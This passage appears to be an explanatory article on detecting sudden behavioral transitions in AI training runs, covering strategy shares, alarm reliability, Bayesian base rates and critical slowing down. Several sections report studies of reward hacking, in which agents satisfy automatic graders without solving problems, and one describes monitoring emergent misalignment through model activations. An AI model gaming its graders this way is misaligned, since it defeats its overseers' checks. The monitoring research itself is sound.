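# Early-warning signals of behavioral transitions in learning systems

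## Behavioral transitions in training, and what can be measured before them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number its designers set so that high totals match the behavior they want. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the agent's choices shift toward actions that have led to more reward.

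That shift can be sudden. An agent may solve a task one way for most of a training run, then switch to another way within a short stretch. Researchers call these changes phase transitions, strategy switches or breakthroughs, and the term *behavioral transition* covers all of them. Some are welcome, such as the first use of a tool. Others are unwelcome, as when the agent finds a loophole in the reward or its performance collapses, and whoever runs the training would like a warning. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for similar warnings in lakes, forests and ocean currents. Critical slowing down, one of the signals proposed for learning systems, comes from their work.

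### Policies, rollouts and returns

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action available in each state, so the agent may act differently when it returns to the same state. A *rollout*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete attempt at the task during training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a rabbit on a grid of four cells. The rabbit moves east and gets nothing, then north onto a carrot for +10, then west onto a hazardous cell for −100.

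The *return* is the total reward, here −90 over the three moves. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying each by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the rabbit's three moves give a return of 0 + 9 − 81 = −72. A *value estimate* is the agent's prediction of the return it will get from a given state onward if it keeps its current policy. Often a second neural network, the critic, makes this prediction alongside the policy network. The learning algorithm compares the actual outcome with the prediction and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted.

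In *self-play*, an agent learns against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Open-ended training* is a broader term for training that keeps generating new tasks, opponents or behaviors and has no fixed end point. Self-play can supply part of this, because each new strategy on one side creates a new problem for the other.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, seekers earned the opposite, and nobody earned anything for touching an object. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. Some 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and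 within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies. But at around 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built. The intervals between new strategies varied so much that training time alone would have been a poor predictor of the next one. *AgentGarten* (2026) used the same game with a pretrained agent that can reason about past play, and that agent also developed tool use and counter-strategies.

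### The strategy share

Identifying when a transition happened requires a quantity that changes. The *strategy share* is the fraction of an agent's rollouts, or of a population of agents, that use a given strategy at a given point in training. A behavioral transition is a change in which strategy the agent or population mostly uses. The share stays near one level for a long period, moves to a new level, and stays near it for another long period, with the move happening quickly compared with these stable periods.

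In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) followed 325 training runs on coding problems and logged at every step the fraction of rollouts that showed reward hacking, which here means satisfying the automatic grader without solving the problem. They defined the *onset* as the first step at which that fraction reached one half.

Tracking the average return is no substitute for tracking the share of rollouts that use each strategy. Suppose an agent has to carry parcels across a yard, and strategy A goes around a fence while strategy B goes through a gap in it. If both earn exactly 10 points, the agent could switch entirely from A to B without changing the average return. Now suppose that B earns 10.1 points because its route is a little shorter, that B begins as one rollout in a million, and that training doubles the odds of B against A every 100 steps.

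| Training step | Share of B | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.00 |
| 1,700 | 12% | 10.01 |
| 2,000 | 51% | 10.05 |
| 2,300 | 89% | 10.09 |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 10.10 |

Nearly all of the visible change occurs between steps 1,700 and 2,300. The average return rises by 0.1 in total. If returns from single rollouts have a standard deviation of 2 and each step averages 100 rollouts, the average varies by about 0.2 from step to step by chance. Smoothing over a hundred steps would reveal the rise, but only once the switch was well under way. The critic doesn't reveal the switch either, because its prediction of roughly 10 points stays accurate throughout.

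The odds of B grow at the same rate throughout training, with no speedup at step 1,700. B's share looks flat early on only because a small number that doubles remains small for a long time. A measurement that could detect a share of one in a million would show B growing from the start. With 100 rollouts per step, though, B appears only about once in ten steps even at step 1,000. Real training is also less regular than this. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset, while one that hardly hacked at all could find the exploit and amplify it quickly.

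Self-play makes the return even less informative. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent playing a copy of itself averages exactly zero, whatever its strategy. Hide-and-seek is not symmetric, so its rewards do change, but Baker and colleagues noted that they may not reflect a new skill. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes. Reward can also rise while accuracy falls, as it did for 1,302 steps in a case described in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training language models by reinforcement learning.

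Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples rather than from reward, offers a real counterpart to A and B. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained to label handwritten characters. Each question included two labeled examples, one of them from the correct class. The network could copy the label from the matching example, or it could recall the character's label from training and choose it from the two shown. Both methods give the correct answer on the training data, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore built a test set with the two labels swapped, on which copying scores 1 and recall scores 0. The network mostly copied at first, but between roughly 3 million and 20 million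 training sequences the balance shifted to recall and stayed there. Whether this slow change counts as a transition depends on how long the stable periods around it last.

Studies of abrupt transitions need a rule for what counts as abrupt and a rule for when the change begins. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) fits an S-shaped curve to each participant's performance and calls a switch abrupt when the curve's steepest slope exceeds every slope in a control group. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three straight segments, for stagnation, abrupt improvement and plateau, and dates the change to the point where the first two meet. For the parcel agent, that point would fall near step 1,700, while the half-share rule gives 2,000. A signal at step 1,850 would therefore come too late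 under the three-segment rule but 150 steps early under the half-share rule.

### Jumps of other kinds

Research on abrupt change in neural networks often concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) plots the performance of many language models against the computation used to train them. On some tasks, performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above chance. Each point on such a curve is a separate model rather than a stage of one run, so the curve can't show whether a signal came before the change. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking in four environments while varying model capacity, the resolution of the agent's actions, the noise in its observations and training time. They found thresholds at which behavior changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply.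 Only a threshold in training time is a behavioral transition in the sense used here, because a designer fixes the other three before a run.

Apparent jumps in performance as model size increases can also be partly due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the scores of models trained from different random starting points fall into two clusters. If only one model is trained at each size, a move from the lower cluster to the upper can look like a threshold in size.

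A coarse metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which a hidden score grows smoothly with scale, but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a pass mark, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. Requiring an exact match has a similar effect. A model that gets each of ten symbols right with probability 0.8 produces a perfect answer 11% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 35%, and at 0.99 to 90%. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported emergent abilities were artifacts of this kind.

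*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong accuracy on multiple-choice tests with two continuous measures, one of them the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the tipping point remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures that jump together. The survey also warns that a metric can hide jumps, since the average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly.

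The strategy share is open to the same objection, because it depends on a chosen rule for which rollouts count as B. If the rule is "the agent pushed the box more than two meters", and the typical push grows slowly from zero to four meters, the share jumps from near 0 to near 1 even though the behavior changes gradually. Plotting the distance as well would show this. Baker and colleagues did something close to it when they tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked.

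The last distortion comes from using a logarithmic horizontal axis. The commentary site Mind Matters (2023) described a hypothetical model whose accuracy rises in a straight line with its number of parameters. On a logarithmic axis, the same steady rise looks like a sudden jump. The same happens with training time. If a skill improves evenly over 100,000 steps, a tenth of the improvement has happened by step 10,000, and a logarithmic plot fits the other nine tenths into the same width as the stretch from step 1,000 to step 10,000.

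Step counts can mislead too, since the optimizer may move the weights further in some steps than in others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checked for this by plotting an abrupt change against steps, the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had traveled. The change was abrupt on every axis. The unit also matters in reinforcement learning. When Baker and colleagues used more data in each update, the agents reached the ramp defense in fewer updates but in nearly the same number of episodes. With larger batches, a warning that comes a fixed number of episodes ahead therefore leaves fewer updates in which to act on it.

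### The candidate signals

Researchers have proposed signals of several kinds, which differ in where one has to look.

| Where to look | Signal | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Critical slowing down | Slower and slower recovery from small disturbances |
| Behavior | Novelty rate | How many behaviors unlike those already on record appear per unit of training |
| Learning algorithm | Policy entropy | How spread out the agent's choice of actions is |
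| Learning algorithm | Variance of value estimates | How widely the predicted returns scatter |
| Losses and weights | Loss correlations | Whether errors on a fixed set of examples begin to rise and fall together |
| Losses and weights | Landscape geometry | The shape of the loss as a function of the weights, near their current values |

Looking inside a network can help because its mechanisms and its behavior need not change at the same time. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to handle new ones only much later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) in which the circuit for the general solution grows gradually before accuracy on new examples jumps. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a geometric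 measure that spiked before the jump in 11 of 13 runs on a language task. Neither case involves an agent, opponents or a reward. The geometry can also change at the same time as the behavior, giving no warning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that most of the stages it identifies from the loss landscape coincide with shifts in what the network computes and how it responds.

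To give early warning, a signal in the table should move before the strategy share does, consistently across runs, and should not move when no transition follows. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all demonstrations that an internal change precedes a behavioral one are retrospective: researchers study the finished network, choose a measure, and then go back over the saved checkpoints.

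## What a warning must do to count as reliable

Someone watching a live run, unlike someone going back over its checkpoints, doesn't know when a transition will come, or whether one will come at all. To be of use during the run, a warning needs five parts:

- a signal, which is a quantity that one can measure during training;
- a threshold, which the researcher fixes before seeing the run;
- a lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the transition, long enough to act on;
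- a hit rate, the share of transitions that had an alarm before them;
- a false-alarm rate, the share of runs (or stretches of training) without a transition in which the alarm went off anyway.

For the parcel agent, the signal could be the share of rollouts that go through the gap, with a threshold of 1%. The odds of strategy B double every 100 steps, so its share passes 1% near step 1,330 and one half near step 1,990. The lead time is about 660 steps, or a little over an hour at ten steps a minute. That is long enough for a script to pause the run, but too short for an engineer who reads the logs once a day. The hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on what happens in other runs. If B often reaches 1% and then dies out, most alarms will be false.

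*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates transitions by applying 12 pairs of thresholds, all set in advance, and taking the onset step that the most pairs agree on. This avoids judging noisy curves by eye.

### Warning, detection, forecast and explanation

A monitor can detect a transition accurately without giving advance warning of it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied language models that learn from a narrow set of harmful answers and then behave badly on unrelated subjects. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured the model's internal activity along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and used it to predict how many of its answers were misaligned. On datasets not used for calibration, the monitor had an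 AUC of 0.989. (The AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But in the 24 runs that crossed the danger line of 6% misaligned answers, the alarm came before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero. The monitor is still useful for detection, because reading activations takes less computation than generating and grading answers.

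A forecast comes before training starts. Deng and colleagues used a few small reference runs to predict when reward hacking would take over under a training recipe they had not yet run. Such a forecast can help a developer choose between recipes, but it can't give the step at which a particular run will change. Repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different times, so the forecast is a distribution.

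A reliable warning must be detectable before the transition occurs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, set aside the large literature on locating a change in a completed record because it is of little use for advance notice. Knowing when the change happened can also make a signal look clearer than it would in real time. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes a measure that falls through the value 1 at grokking when runs are aligned by their own grokking times. When the same runs are averaged by ordinary training time, no clear crossing appears because their grokking times span a factor of ten. The paper's comparison with runs that never grokked is better evidence of a warning, because the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before the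 behavior changed.

### How often an alarm is right

Lowering the threshold catches more transitions but raises more false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports the whole trade-off. They tracked the probability that a small network gave to the right answer on 100 fixed examples, fitted a simple linear model to its recent values, and used the error of that fit as the signal. The alarm went off when the error exceeded some multiple of the run's baseline. Among runs with new random starting points, 5 grokked and 12 did not.

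| Alarm rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 40% | 25% | not reported |

The lead times include only correct alarms. A ROC curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) explains that the curve runs from one corner, where the threshold is so high that no alarm ever sounds, to the opposite corner, where it is so low that the alarm never stops. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. Wang and colleagues' signal has an AUC of about 0.93, but under their chosen rule it gave a false alarm in half of the runs that never grokked.

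Even both rates together don't tell an operator how often an alarm is right, because that depends on how common transitions are. Suppose a run contains 1,000 monitoring windows and 20 of them come just before a transition. An alarm with a hit rate of 80% goes off in 16 of the 20. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also goes off in 98 of the other 980. That makes 114 alarms, of which 16 are right, or 14%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

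P(transition | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.14

If 20 of 1,000 windows precede a transition, a monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate will be right in only 14% of its alarms. A perfect hit rate would raise this only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62%. If 200 of the windows preceded a transition, two-thirds of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, yet its AUC would not change. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) therefore warns that ROC scores can give a false impression of reliability when transitions are rare. It recommends a method from research on predicting epileptic seizures, which is to run the same analysis on surrogates, randomized copies that break any real link between signal and event, and see how well they score.

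Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the harm of a missed shift compares with the burden of responding to false alarms. *Early warning signals* (2013) points out that many false alarms may be acceptable if missing a shift would be worse than all of them combined. In the example, an operator responds to about seven alarms for each real one. That is a small burden if each response means saving a checkpoint and reading some rollouts, but almost certainly not if it means abandoning the run.

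### The prosecutor's fallacy

The monitor in this example goes off before 80% of transitions, and 14% of its alarms are followed by a transition. Confusing these two figures is the prosecutor's fallacy, named for the way a prosecutor may mistake the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that someone who matches it is innocent.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that testing warning signals only on past collapses can make the signals look more reliable than they are. Researchers have often tested them this way because they can seldom make a lake or a coral reef collapse on purpose. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system that could collapse but held its parameters constant, so that it never moved closer to a tipping point. Random fluctuations still made some runs collapse. The researchers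 measured variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before it), which are both supposed to rise as a tipping point approaches. Both rose more often before these chance collapses than in the runs as a whole, so a researcher who had only the collapsed records would have mistaken the rises for early warnings.

A system needs a series of pushes in the same direction to leave a stable state by chance. Shortly before it leaves, it is unusually far from its average and each value is close to the last, so variance and autocorrelation rise. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up by the same authors, adds that any unusually large fluctuation can produce the same misleading signal, even if the system then returns to normal. Experiments with replicates avoid this error because the researcher also sees the runs that did not collapse.

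Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analyzed ten honeybee hives, five with a parasitic mite and five that beekeepers had treated against it. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived. Variance and autocorrelation of the hive temperature often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in surviving colonies, which a study of only the collapsed colonies would have missed. In daily data, variance had an AUC of 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48, both worse than guessing. A falling average temperature did better, with an AUC of 0.57, and 0.66 in readings taken every 20 minutes. Ten hives are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the results do not support the more elaborate indicators. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning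 signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although no transition follows.

### How the same error enters machine learning

People who train models tend to study the runs that failed. Verma writes that most failed runs show warning signs, such as a steady slide in policy entropy, 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. This is a claim about the hit rate, but working out how often the alarm would be right also requires knowing how many healthy runs show the same slide. Verma advises setting every threshold before the run starts, which removes one source of hindsight.

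*LEGO-RL* (2026) derives several monitoring criteria from a single collapsed run of a coding agent. One is the consistency between rollouts and training, which fell below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the team stopped the run by hand. According to the same analysis, learning had already ended at step 17, four steps before this alarm.

Logging many metrics and then picking the one that moved first can also produce a false warning signal. If 108 unrelated metrics each had a 5% chance of looking predictive, about five of them would, and the chance of at least one would be 99.6%. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) had to withdraw a signal they had found in one training run. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and used it to plan landings for a simulated spacecraft.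 In that run, landing performance rose and then collapsed, and a measure of the model's internal geometry turned about 60 epochs before performance did. In the other runs where they could compare the two, the measure turned 90 to 155 epochs after performance.

They then screened 108 candidates, 27 metrics with four summaries of each, on 17 runs. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome. To test whether a search this large could produce such a correlation by chance, they shuffled the outcomes among the runs many times and recorded the highest correlation among the 108 each time. None of the real correlations passed this test, and on 12 new runs the best candidate's correlation fell to −0.17 on one measure of collapse and −0.09 on the other. An alarm rule they had fixed in advance also missed most collapses in later runs.

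To see whether variance is rising, a researcher has to choose how many past steps each window averages over and how far successive windows overlap. Boettiger and Hastings note in *Quantifying Limits to Detection* that these choices vary across the literature and can change the result. Overlapping windows also share data, so neighboring values resemble each other. The standard test for a trend assumes that the values are independent, and with a long enough record it will report a significant trend whether or not a warning exists.

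A warning's reliability is harder to judge from a small number of runs. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained one configuration from the same seed on two different graphics cards, and it collapsed on one but not the other. Wang and colleagues reported an 80% hit rate on their first group of seeds, but that was four runs out of five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. When they applied their chosen rule to a second group of seeds, it caught none of the transitions.

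### What a sound test includes

The researcher should choose the signal, the window and the threshold on one set of runs and test them on another. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, did most of this for a failure in which an agent's value estimates grow without limit until a safeguard stops the run. Their signal was the growth rate of those estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000. They chose this window using 32 runs of a simulated two-legged walker, then kept it for 32 new runs of the walker and 32 of a four-legged robot. To score each run, they fitted the forecast on all the other seeds in its group. The AUC was 0.78 for the walker and 0.98 for the four-legged robot. In the walker runs that the safeguard stopped, it acted at least 18,000 steps after the forecast.

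The test set must also contain runs without a transition. Of the 64 walker runs, 33 were still going at the end of the training budget, which made it possible to count false alarms. Such runs can also rule out a popular signal, the share of inactive units in the network. Many units have often gone inactive when the value estimates blow up, and some training systems treat this as a sign of trouble. But Bu and colleagues found networks that kept learning and never diverged even with more than three quarters of their units inactive. Among the walker runs, the share of inactive units predicted failure no better than chance.

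Each recipe needs enough repeated seeds to put a useful range around both rates. Calculating the net computing saved also helps, because it shows the effect of false alarms. When Bu and colleagues used their signal to abort runs early, they counted a full run's computing against every mistaken abort and still saved 9.9% of the computing on held-out walker seeds.

Finally, the signal has to beat a trivial baseline. Bu and colleagues compared their forecast of when a run would fail with a constant guess, the median failure time of the other runs. The forecast's average error was 7,850 steps on the walker, against 11,310 for the guess, and 3,130 on the four-legged robot, against 9,430. The simplest baseline is an alarm that always sounds at the same step. In one of Wang and colleagues' main settings, grokking came at step 3,398 on average, with a spread of 361. An alarm set to step 2,500 would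 have given about 900 steps' notice of a typical transition without measuring anything. It would also have sounded in every run that never grokked, but the loosest rule in their table is hardly more selective, with a false-alarm rate of 92%. In hide-and-seek, a fixed-step alarm would do badly, but a signal would still have to beat the agents' reward curves or the distance they moved the boxes.

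## Critical slowing down

A system in a stable state returns to it after a small push. As the state comes closer to losing its stability, the return takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to the physics of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Ecologists adopted it because the same derivation applies to any system near a stable state.

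### From slow recovery to rising variance

Let y be the distance between a system and its stable state. If the system returns at recovery rate k, then

dy/dt = −ky, so y(t) = y(0) e^(−kt)

When a disturbance decays at rate k, the recovery time, 1/k, is the time it takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. After one unit of time, 37% of the disturbance remains if k = 1, and 90% remains if k = 0.1.

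Most systems never receive one clean push followed by quiet. Small random pushes arrive all the time, and adding them with strength s gives

dy = −ky dt + s dW

where dW is a random push with mean zero and variance dt. The variance V of y settles where two effects balance. In a short time dt, the pull toward the stable state lowers V by 2kV dt, and the pushes raise it by s² dt. Setting 2kV equal to s² gives

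V = s² / 2k

The correlation between readings one time unit apart follows from the decay. A fraction e^(−k) of the first reading survives in the second, and the pushes in between are unrelated to the first, so the correlation is e^(−k). For s = 1:

| Recovery rate k | Recovery time | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

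The noise strength s affects the variance but not the correlation. A variance of 5 can therefore mean that k has fallen to 0.1, or that k is still 1 and s has grown to 3.16. In the second case the correlation stays at 0.37, which is why researchers usually look for the variance and correlation to rise together.

### Why the recovery rate reaches zero

The commonest way for a stable state to vanish is a fold bifurcation. Its simplest form, which Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, use as one of their reference cases, is

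dx/dt = μ − x²

where μ is a condition that changes slowly from outside. While μ is positive, x stands still at two values, √μ and −√μ. Above √μ, x falls. Between the two values it rises. Below −√μ it falls without limit. So √μ is a stable state, and −√μ marks the edge beyond which the system does not come back.

To find the recovery rate, write x = √μ + y and expand:

dy/dt = −2√μ y − y²

For small y the last term is negligible, so k = 2√μ. As μ falls to zero, the stable state and the edge move together and k goes to zero. When μ is negative, x has no stable state.

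Much of the fall in k comes late. If μ falls steadily from 1 to 0, k falls only from 2 to 1 in the first three quarters of the time, and reaches 0.2 with 1% of the time left. But k² falls in a straight line, and Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, describe a warning method that uses this. The method is to estimate k² over time, extend the line to a fixed horizon, and raise the alarm if the extended line falls below a threshold. They also show that the extension can go wrong if the outside condition reverses, if a different direction of the system becomes the weakest, or if the system is still too far from the fold for the square-root rule to apply.

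Noise also sets a limit. In this example the gap between the stable state and the edge is 2√μ, which equals k. When k = 0.1, noise of strength 0.01 gives y a standard deviation of about 0.02, well inside the gap. Noise of strength 0.1 would give 0.22, more than twice the gap, so the system would have left the stable state before k fell that far. (The table for s = 1 assumes that the pull stays linear however far the system strays, and near this fold it doesn't.)

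### Estimating it from a record

Nobody observes k directly in an ordinary record, so the usual procedure estimates it from the fluctuations:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the series and subtract it, leaving the fluctuations.
2. Compute the variance and the correlation between successive readings inside a window, then slide the window along the record.
3. Test whether the resulting values rise.

Removing the trend matters because a trend looks like slowing. If an agent's return climbs steadily by 10 within a window, the climb alone adds about 8.3 to the variance (10² / 12) and pushes the correlation between successive readings toward 1. But subtracting a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. Taking differences between successive readings removes a straight trend but distorts the correlation.

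Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 readings as a minimum window length and half the record as a common initial choice. Even 50 readings give an imprecise estimate. If the true correlation is 0.90, the standard error is about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish 0.85 from 0.90 with a single window. Only two windows of half the record fit without overlapping. Some researchers fix the start of the window and lengthen it as readings accumulate. This gives steadier estimates, but the old readings dilute a late change.

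Most studies measure the trend with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of values in which the later one is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The five values 0.37, 0.40, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.61 form ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so τ = 0.8. To judge whether 0.8 is unusual, a researcher can compute τ for surrogates that keep the record's overall correlation but scramble its timing. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the kind of surrogate matters too, especially where the record has gaps.

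The test should also allow for a fall in variance and correlation. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe *critical speeding up*, in which the region around the stable state narrows instead of flattening, and the system returns to that state faster as the transition approaches. A test for a rise alone would miss this, but a test that accepts either direction is more likely to raise a false alarm.

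### Five premises, and when training meets them

If the following hold, theory predicts that variance and correlation will rise before the transition:

1. The system sits near a stable state.
2. Some condition drifts slowly in one direction and weakens that state.
3. The noise is small, and its strength stays the same.
4. The measured quantity moves when the system moves in the weakening direction.
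5. There are many readings per recovery time, and many recovery times per window.

Du Plessis and colleagues list similar assumptions for climate and other physical systems, and note that researchers do not always state them and often have no clear way to check them. Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others in a training run.

An agent on a plateau may be near a stable state. If its strategy share stays around one level and returns there after an unusual batch of rollouts shifts the policy, it has a measurable recovery rate. An agent that is still improving has no such rate. The parcel agent doesn't have one either, because its share of strategy B grows from the start and the policy never returns to pure A after a disturbance. Its switch can therefore happen without any slowing beforehand.

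The designer often controls the drifting condition. Many training recipes gradually lower the reward for exploration or raise the difficulty of the task, and a steady cut in exploration during a game is perhaps the closest match to the theory. In self-play, the opponent's improvement can also serve as the drifting condition, without being scheduled. The drift must be slow compared with the recovery time, so that the condition hardly changes while a disturbance dies away. A curriculum that jumps to a new stage violates this assumption, as does a learning rate that drops tenfold at a set step.

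Steady noise is the premise that training breaks most routinely. Take one weight of a network near the bottom of a valley in the loss, under plain gradient descent. Let η be the learning rate (the size of each update) and h the curvature (how steeply the valley's sides rise). Each update removes a fraction ηh of the weight's distance from the bottom, so the correlation between successive steps is 1 − ηh. The random choice of training examples adds noise. For small ηh, the variance of the weight is roughly proportional to η / (hB), where B is the number of examples in a batch. Starting from ηh = 0.1:

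| What changes | Variance | Correlation | Is the state weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature halves | about doubles | 0.90 → 0.95 | Yes |
| Learning rate halves | about halves | 0.90 → 0.95 | No |
| Learning rate doubles | about doubles | 0.90 → 0.80 | No |
| Batch shrinks to a quarter | four times as large | stays at 0.90 | No |
| Learning rate halves and batch shrinks to a quarter | about doubles | 0.90 → 0.95 | No |

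Requiring variance and correlation to rise together rules out the simpler false alarms. But the first and last rows are identical, so a schedule that changes both the learning rate and the batch size can still reproduce the whole signal with no transition near. Real optimizers are more complicated than this, and in reinforcement learning the noise also changes as the policy does. At a minimum, an analyst should compare the indicators only across stretches with the same learning rate and batch size. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend measuring how long a system takes to recover from small, deliberate disturbances, because growing noise can raise the variance even when no bifurcation is near. This is practical in training because an engineer can copy a checkpoint, nudge the weights, train the copy for a few hundred steps and time its recovery, leaving the main run untouched.

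A measured quantity can also fail to reflect the weakening, as the average return would for the parcel agent. Bury and colleagues found this in a simulated epidemic in which falling trust in vaccines leads to an outbreak. Variance, correlation and their own detector all worked little better than chance on the number of infected people, but the share of people who favored vaccination did give a warning. A network has far more quantities to choose from. One response is to search for the slow direction in how losses on a fixed set of examples vary together.

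Training provides the most readings, since most systems log something at every step, but the interval between readings still has to suit the recovery time. If disturbances shrink by a factor of e every 100 steps and behavior is measured only at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, successive readings have a correlation of e^(−10), effectively zero. A tenfold fall in the recovery rate k would raise it only to 0.37.

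Strategy shares are also difficult to use because they are estimated from samples. With 100 rollouts per step and a true share of 10%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the true share has a standard deviation of 1 point, 90% of the measured variance is sampling error, and a true autocorrelation of 0.90 is measured as 0.09. Using 1,000 rollouts would raise the measured autocorrelation to about 0.47, even though the agent had not changed.

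### Where slowing has been measured directly

A laser gives off no light until its pump power, the power that drives it, passes a threshold. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, disturbed a laser by briefly changing how much light its cavity loses, and measured how long the resulting pulse lasted. They applied 100 one-microsecond disturbances at a fixed pump power and averaged the pulses, because single pulses varied greatly near the threshold. The average pulse was longest at the threshold, as the theory predicts.

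The measurement was harder to use as a warning. Far below the threshold, kicks that short produced no response, but kicks of 2.5 microseconds did. The pulses lengthened as the pump approached 98% of the threshold, then shortened abruptly. Simulations suggested that this happened because a long kick temporarily lowers the threshold, so the laser starts to switch on instead of recovering. An earlier attempt by some of the same researchers disturbed the pump itself and found no slowing, because below the threshold the pump does not affect the light's intensity, so the fourth premise failed even though physicists know the system's equations.

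The researchers then raised the pump continuously, to resemble a drifting condition. The response was now slowest after the threshold, when the laser lit up, and this delay grew with the speed of the rise. Their theory predicted that the response time would peak 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% past the threshold for three speeds, each double the last, and the measurements partly agreed. When they lowered the pump instead, there was no such delay, and the response slowed steadily as the pump approached the threshold. Slowing down can therefore provide early warning when the pump is lowered but little or none when it is raised.

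Ecologists have made comparable measurements. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite an experiment by Veraart and colleagues in which a population in a small aquatic system recovered more slowly from minor disturbances as it approached its transition. They also cite a satellite study of tropical and subtropical vegetation from 1982 to 2012, which used droughts as natural disturbances. Areas where recovery had slowed were more likely to lose vegetation permanently later. This is stronger evidence than rising variance in a record chosen because it ended in collapse.

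### Seizures, ocean currents and students

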